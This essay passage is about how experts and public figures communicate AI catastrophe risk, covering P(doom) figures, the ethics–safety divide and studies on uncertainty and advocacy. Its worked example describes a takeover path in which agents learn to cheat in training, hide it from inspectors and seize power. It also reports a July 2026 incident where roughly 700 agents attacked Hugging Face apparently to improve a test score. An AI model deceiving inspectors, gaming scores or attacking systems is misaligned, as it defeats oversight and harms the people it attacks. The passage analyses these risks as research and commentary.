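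Mark Zuckerberg makes a commercial version of the argument. He said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was a greater risk for Meta. He expects superintelligence soon and thinks ordinary people should have their own. He acknowledges that superintelligence raises new safety concerns. Neither he nor Trump gives a probability of disaster.

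The best argument on this side comes from Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence. In a 2026 working paper, he compared developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 60 million people die every year, and a very capable AI might find cures for much of what kills them. If it would eventually prevent half these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. If we count only people alive today, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

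Someone who accepts Hinton's 10% should therefore agree to wait a year even if that removes only a twentieth of the risk. If the whole risk is 0.1%, even removing all of it wouldn't justify the wait. The calculation also assumes that AI will deliver the cures and that a slowdown would postpone them. But a government could delay dangerous general-purpose systems while continuing with medical ones, as Soares proposes. Bostrom himself thinks a short pause just before the most powerful systems go into use may be wise.

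The argument about China depends on how close the race is. Romero thought China was too far behind for a modest slowdown to matter. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold the country back, which suggests Beijing won't readily agree to a joint limit. But the US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear a swarm of agents that neither controls, and in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

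Trump gains politically from the investment and growth that AI brings, and Meta, which gave $1 million to his inauguration, spent about $70 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. An expensive disaster that slower development would have prevented, or a slowdown that cost little, would be evidence against their position. Even this administration accepts some restraint, since its accord with the companies recommends voluntary safeguards.

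### The seven positions and the voices of 2015

| Position | Timing | Chance of catastrophe | Remedy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: Yudkowsky, Soares | Perhaps within a decade | Over 50% in a decade (Soares) | Halt training of general-purpose AI | Reliable ways to read and set a model's goals |
| Make it safer: Hinton, Bengio | Perhaps a few years | About 10% in a decade (Hinton) | Laws, and AI without goals | Rarer and milder incidents as models improve |
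| Warn and build: Amodei, Altman | Rapid progress has begun | 25% that things go very badly (Amodei) | Outside evaluators and slower progress | Rivals that ignore good examples |
| Injustice first: Gebru, Bender, Hanna, AI Now | Harm is happening now | Negligible for rogue AI | Liability, unions, limits on companies | Large gains in ability, or wider control of AI |
| Normal technology: Narayanan, Kapoor | Effects spread over decades | They decline to estimate it | Resilience | Rapid use in dangerous work with little supervision |
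| Wrong methods: LeCun, Marcus | Only after new ideas | Low for today's systems | New designs, and regulation for Marcus | Marcus loses his bet |
| Build faster: Trump, Zuckerberg | Soon, for Zuckerberg | Neither gives one | Investment and few rules | A disaster that delay would have prevented |

Steinhardt opened his 2015 essay with a shorter list of people and groups discussing the risks: three AI researchers (Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich), two entrepreneurs (Musk and Bill Gates) and two institutes (Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's). The list included no politicians and nobody known mainly for work on discrimination or corporate power. Nobody on it ran a company that sold advanced AI, though Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

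Several of these figures have since changed roles. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. Yudkowsky's institute, which once hoped to solve the technical problem, now campaigns to stop the technology. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, and he has moved from warning about superintelligence to asking how soon we should want it. Russell has changed least, and signed both the pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence. The most striking change is that people who make money from advanced AI now issue some of the best-known warnings about it. Readers in 2015 could question whether a speaker understood the technology, but many speakers in 2026 plainly do, so readers now have to consider their commercial interests.

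### Are there two camps?

Bristow and colleagues argue that "ethics" and "safety" are stereotypes that leave out most people in the debate. They list other groups, such as supporters of open-source software, security specialists, investors and people in poorer countries. They also list many questions on which views vary independently, including whether a few companies have too much power, whether AI can soon do most paid work, and how far anyone can steer the technology.

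We can't predict what people want governments to do from how powerful they expect AI to become. Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg both expect superintelligence, but Yudkowsky wants to ban it, while Zuckerberg wants to give it to everyone. LeCun and Marcus have similar doubts about language models, but only Marcus has campaigned for a new regulator. Bender would accept much stricter rules for a technology she thinks is overrated.

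Some people also combine concerns that the stereotypes keep apart. David Krueger runs a non-profit that works on risks to society as a whole, and the Los Angeles Times quotes his worry that people are handing AI "more and more power", including decisions about whom to kill in war, which an AI ethics researcher could also say. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi fit neither stereotype in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In an extract published by beSpacific, they mock writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve every human institution.

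Bristow and colleagues still find one real difference that underlies many others. People on the safety side generally think that developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while people on the ethics side think this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Anyone who accepts the first view will naturally care more about extinction. The two groups' values also tend to differ, since the safety side tries to protect as many people as possible and the ethics side gives priority to people who are already badly off.

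The division is clearer among researchers than among public figures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers as disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, 26 of them from AI ethics. Another 72 discussed both fields' concerns without examining the disagreements, and 59 tried to join the two.

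The researchers checked the language model's scores for 272 of the papers. At first, they and the model agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.48 for how much a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 for how far it combined the two. The researchers then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the model influenced these changes, the higher figures are a poor independent check. The researchers also looked at only 100 of the papers the model had first classed as disengaged, so they may have missed some that engaged with the other side. Even if they missed a hundred, well over 90% would remain disengaged.

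Contact between the fields is mostly about values. About 30% of the hostile papers, and a similar share of those that tried to join the fields, dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Some used methods from safety research to examine whose values a model should follow, while others expressed doubt that anyone could combine the values of people who disagree. None of the 91 papers in the first two groups addressed making models resistant to attack.

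In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers together. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If people chose their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

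But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were with their own side. Together these figures give exactly 83.1% if only two kinds of author are counted, so authors who worked on both must have been left out or assigned to one side. Either way, the headline figure makes the community look more divided than it is in the data.

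Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. When the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. A few prolific people connect almost any network of scientists, so most of this pattern isn't specific to safety and ethics. Their evidence that the fields are far apart is stronger, since only 16.9% of pairs of authors from opposite fields were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

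Some of the distance may come from differences in method. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Those with a technical background worked with other disciplines less often and placed less value on studies of human subjects. An engineer who measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice and a sociologist who interviews its users may both worry about the same harms to teenagers, but publish in different places and never read each other's work. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so researchers elsewhere may be further apart.

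## How to state a risk so that others can use it

An engineer and a sociologist who worry about the same teenagers could use each other's work more easily if both said exactly what harm they meant and how they knew about it. The same precision would help ministers and reporters use what a researcher tells them. A statement about risk is useful if people who disagree with it can find the part they dispute and people who agree can work out what to do next, but most famous statements about AI are too short to allow either.

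### Eight things to say

Eight pieces of information would repair most of these statements. Each one has a cost, which helps to explain why speakers leave it out.

| What to state | Why readers need it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The capability assumed | To tell whether the claim concerns a product on sale or a system nobody has built | The statement dates quickly |
| The path to harm | To look for the weakest step | Critics may refute one path and ignore the rest |
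| Who suffers, and how badly | To choose precautions that fit the harm | An exact harm often sounds less alarming than a vague one |
| The time window | To see which precautions would work soon enough | The speaker can turn out to be wrong in public |
| A probability, or the reason for giving none | To compare the risk with others | Newspapers may quote the number without its conditions |
| Which parts are measurements and which are inferences | To know what to check | The case looks weaker |
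| What would change the speaker's mind | To know what evidence to collect | Opponents will hold the speaker to it |
| The speaker's interests | To decide how much independent evidence to ask for | Some people will stop reading there |

A speaker who separately states the capability involved, the timing, the severity and the level of certainty doesn't need the terms "short-term" and "long-term", which mix all four together.

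Experts are most often careless about severity. Swoboda and colleagues found people on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio did so in a 2023 article about catastrophic risk. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" while arguing that people worried about them too much. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential" only for extinction, which is narrower than the usual definition. Writers who mean that everyone would die can avoid the confusion by writing exactly that.

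A researcher who describes one path to catastrophe should say whether the probability covers that path alone or all of them, because added details make a story easier to believe even though they make it less likely to be true. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, some people estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that killed more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question also covered floods caused by California earthquakes. If the path involves a biological weapon, researchers should leave some details unpublished.

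### "AI is an existential threat"

This sentence leaves out which AI poses the threat, when, and how likely the threat is. A researcher who believes it might write the following instead. The speaker and the percentages are invented, but the July 2026 incident is real.

> I think there is about a 5% chance that by the end of 2036 AI agents will kill most people alive or permanently take control of governments and infrastructure. I am assuming that companies face roughly today's rules and build agents able to do nearly all the work of an AI laboratory. The 5% covers only the path I worry about most, which begins with training that rewards cheating. The agents learn to hide the cheating from inspectors, their developer lets them build the next models, and those models keep the same habits and use their position to gain power. We have seen agents cheat, as in July 2026, when about 700 of them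 joined an attack on another company, apparently in large part to get a better test score. Nobody has seen agents keep a secret plan going for months, and I am inferring that more capable ones could. The 5% is a judgement, and a sensible colleague could say 1% or 20%. I would lower it a lot if inspectors repeatedly found harmful aims that another team had deliberately trained into a model. I would raise it if agents at any company hid their work from staff for several weeks. I work for an AI company and own shares in it.

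A security engineer who thinks inspectors will detect the agents' harmful aims can now say so, and a lawyer can ask which rules would make a difference. The researcher could help them further by splitting the 5% into steps. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that companies build such agents by 2036. If they do, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the agents hide harmful aims from inspectors. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that a developer puts them in charge of its research, and then a 50% chance that they take control permanently. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. The engineer may accept everything except the 40%, which he would replace with 4%. His answer is then 0.5%. Because they disagree only about whether the agents can hide their aims, they know they need an experiment on inspection and don't need to discuss politics.

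This method can also mislead. A sceptic can nearly always think of another step, and ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined probability of only about 11%. Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, if agents clever enough to deceive inspectors are also more likely to win a struggle for control, the probability that they win should take that into account.

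### "AI risk is hype"

People who say this may mean that AI products do less than companies claim, that extinction is very unlikely, or that executives issue warnings to impress investors. A sceptic who mainly doubts that AI will cause extinction might write:

> I think the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2036 is below 0.1%, under roughly today's rules. I expect agents to keep getting better at programming and at breaking into computers. But to take control for good they would also need power stations, factories and armies, and I expect the people who run those to be able to cut the agents off. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can break into a company, but not that they could hold on to what they had taken. I infer from other kinds of computer crime that defenders will keep up, but I can't prove it. I am much more worried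 about people who lose benefits or jobs because of software and can't get a person to review their case. I think there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2031 another rich country will find that officials using such software wrongly accused at least 10,000 families. I would change my mind about loss of control if agents kept hold of an important system, such as a regional power grid, for a week while its operators tried to remove them. A foundation that funds research on discrimination pays part of my salary, and I am writing a book about exaggerated claims for AI.

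In this version, the sceptic makes a claim that evidence could refute. To say "hype" is mainly to accuse other people of bad motives, which nobody can refute by pointing to anything an AI system does. The rewritten statement also shows that the two speakers agree about July 2026 and disagree about inspectors and defenders. A funder who reads both statements could pay for tests of each. The sceptic has also made a forecast about injustice that others can check, which critics of catastrophic warnings seldom do.

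Both versions are far too long for a headline. If an editor has room for one sentence, the most important parts to keep are the event, the date, the main condition and the fact that the number is a judgement: "I'd guess there is a 5% chance that AI escapes human control for good by 2036 if the rules stay as they are." The rest can go on a web page for the reporter to link to.

### What a bare P(doom) leaves out

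A P(doom) figure is one of the eight items, and people usually give it without the others needed to interpret it. One person who says 10% may mean extinction within ten years, while another may mean any lasting loss of human influence, at any time. They appear to agree, but the first person should be far more alarmed.

Even two people who use the same definition and date can arrive at a 10% risk of disaster in different ways. One may think there is a 20% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by that date, and a 50% chance of disaster if they do. The other may be certain that it will be built by then but put the chance of disaster at 10%. The first might want to stop anyone from building it, while the second might prefer to improve safety methods that they already expect to work nine times out of ten.

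Governments most need to know how much their actions would change P(doom). Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference. Suppose someone answers 60% on that assumption, but would say 10% if governments acted well, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. Her overall P(doom) is 35%. A minister who hears only "35%" can't tell that she thinks good policy would lower the risk by 50 percentage points. Someone else might also say 35% but think that nothing governments do will make any difference.

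It is also unclear whose opinion the number represents, because some people report what their own arguments imply, while others adjust towards the views of colleagues they respect. Nobody can build a record of accuracy on extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of it.

P(doom) is useful for quickly distinguishing someone who considers the risk negligible from someone who considers it likely, and repeated surveys can show whether a group is becoming more worried. Speakers can avoid most of its problems by adding one sentence that says which event they mean, by what date, and what policy they assume.

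### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Researchers may fear that admitting how little they know will make people stop listening. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. A third saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another third also saw a range, which in this case was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

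Only the sentence clearly reduced trust in the number or in the people who wrote the report. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. Across the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fourth experiment used figures on migration, which divides the British public, and people's opinions of migration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. A range also didn't reduce trust among 1,531 readers of a real article on the *BBC News* website.

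Those figures described the present or the recent past, while warnings about AI describe the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a short-term forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they showed some of 2,309 British adults a forecast of 591 deaths a day from COVID-19 in the coming week. A third of those who saw the forecast were also given a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a hospital statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

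Other studies are less encouraging. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older research in which ranges made a speaker seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, but dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%.

It is also possible that ranges do little harm because people hardly notice them. In the British study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw the wide range of deaths thought the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw no range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that ranges made numbers seem less certain, but doubling the width of a range made no clear difference. If the same is true for AI, a reader might react to "somewhere between 0% and 70%" much as they would to "between 8% and 12%". A speaker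 with a very wide range should explain what it means, for example by saying that the low end would justify ignoring the risk and the high end would justify stopping everything.

The uncertainty about AI also has a different source. Statisticians can calculate the range around an unemployment figure because they know how many people they surveyed. A range around an estimate of extinction risk usually reflects disagreement among people who may all be using bad methods. Kerr and colleagues call doubt about the evidence behind a claim "indirect" uncertainty, and neither team tested it. A neat range could lead readers to trust a guess more than they should. The experiments support giving numbers where there is a basis for them, and they suggest that a vague "we can't be sure" is the worst way to acknowledge uncertainty. Writing "an estimated 10%" is no better, because in the online experiments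 words such as "estimated" and "around" did not lead people to see the figure as uncertain.

### Does advocacy cost credibility?

In an experiment run in 2014 and published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether the public trusts a scientist less for recommending a policy. The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Eos describes six versions of the post. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action in general, or asked for limits on emissions from coal power plants. In the strongest, he asked for more nuclear power plants.

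Only the post about nuclear power made people trust him less, and the drop was small. Trust in scientists in general hardly changed. A member of the team concluded in The Conversation that Americans tolerate some advocacy by scientists but that unpopular proposals need more caution. With about 200 people for each post, the experiment could have missed small losses of credibility. Participants also saw only one post announcing an interview, not the interview itself. In a commentary, the climate scientist Simon Donner said the study was no "green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

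Endorsing a politician is riskier. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* supported Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and told half of them about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. It also lowered their trust in American scientists in general by about 0.15 standard deviations. When Zhang offered them articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, news of the endorsement reduced the share who asked for *Nature*'s from 37% to about 23%.

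The journal gained little in return. Biden supporters thought it slightly better informed, and Zhang found little sign that anyone changed their mind about either candidate. The damage was greatest among Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to take sides. Zhang measured these effects minutes after people read the message, so the effects may have faded.

Zhang thinks the two results are consistent because recommending a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. That is plausible, though the experiments also differed in other ways. One involved an unknown scientist, and the other a famous journal during a pandemic.

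It's hard to say which of them a call to slow down AI resembles. In 2014 Americans had known for years which party wanted stricter climate policy. Opinion on AI divides less clearly by party, and Steve Bannon and Prince Harry both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. But President Trump has refused to slow AI down, so his supporters may increasingly hear such a call as criticism of him. Dave Wilson also had no financial interest in climate policy, while many people who warn about AI work for companies that sell it. Climate scientists mostly agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. The safest conclusion is that a researcher can probably recommend a specific safety rule without losing much credibility, but should expect to lose much more with half the audience by recommending a candidate.

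### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares's March 2026 survey is about AI itself, but it measures how much an event persuaded its audience. About 180 people came to hear Soares, who spoke for 13 minutes, answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. Eighty-nine people completed the survey before and after the event, each time choosing one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

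The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, using the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject changed most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

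The study had no comparison group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a persuasive speaker and a worried audience. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the change. Respondents may have felt some pressure to agree, even though their answers were anonymous. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, though they report these limits openly. Field's experiment on machine learning professionals, which had comparison groups, found no clear change.

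The newcomers also became surer of their answers, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Some extra confidence may be reasonable, because an hour is enough to learn the main arguments on one side and some replies. But the survey didn't measure whether they understood the risk better. Researchers could test this by asking people afterwards which capability the speaker had assumed, what would have to go wrong, and what the best objection was. A talk that improved those answers without changing anyone's probability would have been more useful than one that moved the median.

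### Assessment, politics and the work of a panel

People sometimes reject a risk assessment because they dislike the policy that comes with it. The distinction Sætra and Danaher draw between evaluating a risk and the politics of risk can help prevent this. They think the AI ethics and regulatory communities are struggling "to think two thoughts at the same time", and that without proper discussion society could fail to manage either short-term or long-term risks.

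A researcher can put the assessment in one section and the recommendation in another. For example, the first section could contain the claim that anyone can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, and the second could contain the recommendation that companies therefore keep such models private, along with the judgement that safety matters more here than open research. A supporter of open models can then use the assessment while disputing the recommendation. Separating them also guards against the hidden advocacy that Pielke criticised.

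Estimates of a risk's probability can never be fully separated from judgments about its priority. Someone has to decide which risks to study and whether $100 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe, and both decisions reflect that person's values. Critics of the 2023 letters would add that talking about extinction is a political choice, whatever the evidence. They may be right, but they still need to say whether they dispute the probability of extinction or the priority it is given.

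The International AI Safety Report is the largest attempt to give governments an assessment of AI without recommending particular policies. It describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks follow and how developers try to manage them. The report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. Bengio chaired a group of more than 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

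Where its contributors disagree, the report usually sets out the positions side by side. It says that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. It then gives the early evidence, which showed no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also says that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. This is a good way to separate what people have observed from what they expect.

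"Some experts" could mean half of them or only two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does similar work for governments, attaches numbers to its words, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI report mostly doesn't do this, and it gives no overall probability of catastrophe. The report may be right that the evidence won't support one, but it could still include the range of its writers' own estimates, with each person's main reason. A minister could then see whether the writers were evenly split or only a few dissented.

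The 2026 edition also covers less than the first edition, omitting the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment that appeared in 2025. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including some that already hurt people, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes. An official trying to prevent another Dutch benefits scandal would find little help in it, since the software in that case was neither general-purpose nor advanced. The narrower scope makes the report easier to write and read, but governments that treat it as a full list of AI's dangers will miss the ones that AI ethics researchers have documented best.

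A panel this large is also slow. It published its judgement that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control five months before agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident doesn't necessarily prove the panel wrong, because breaking into a company is far from escaping control permanently. Shorter updates between editions can help, but more than 100 people can't revise their shared view in a week. An individual researcher who had published an estimate in June, with a list of what would change it, could have said within days of the July disclosures whether the attack was on the list.
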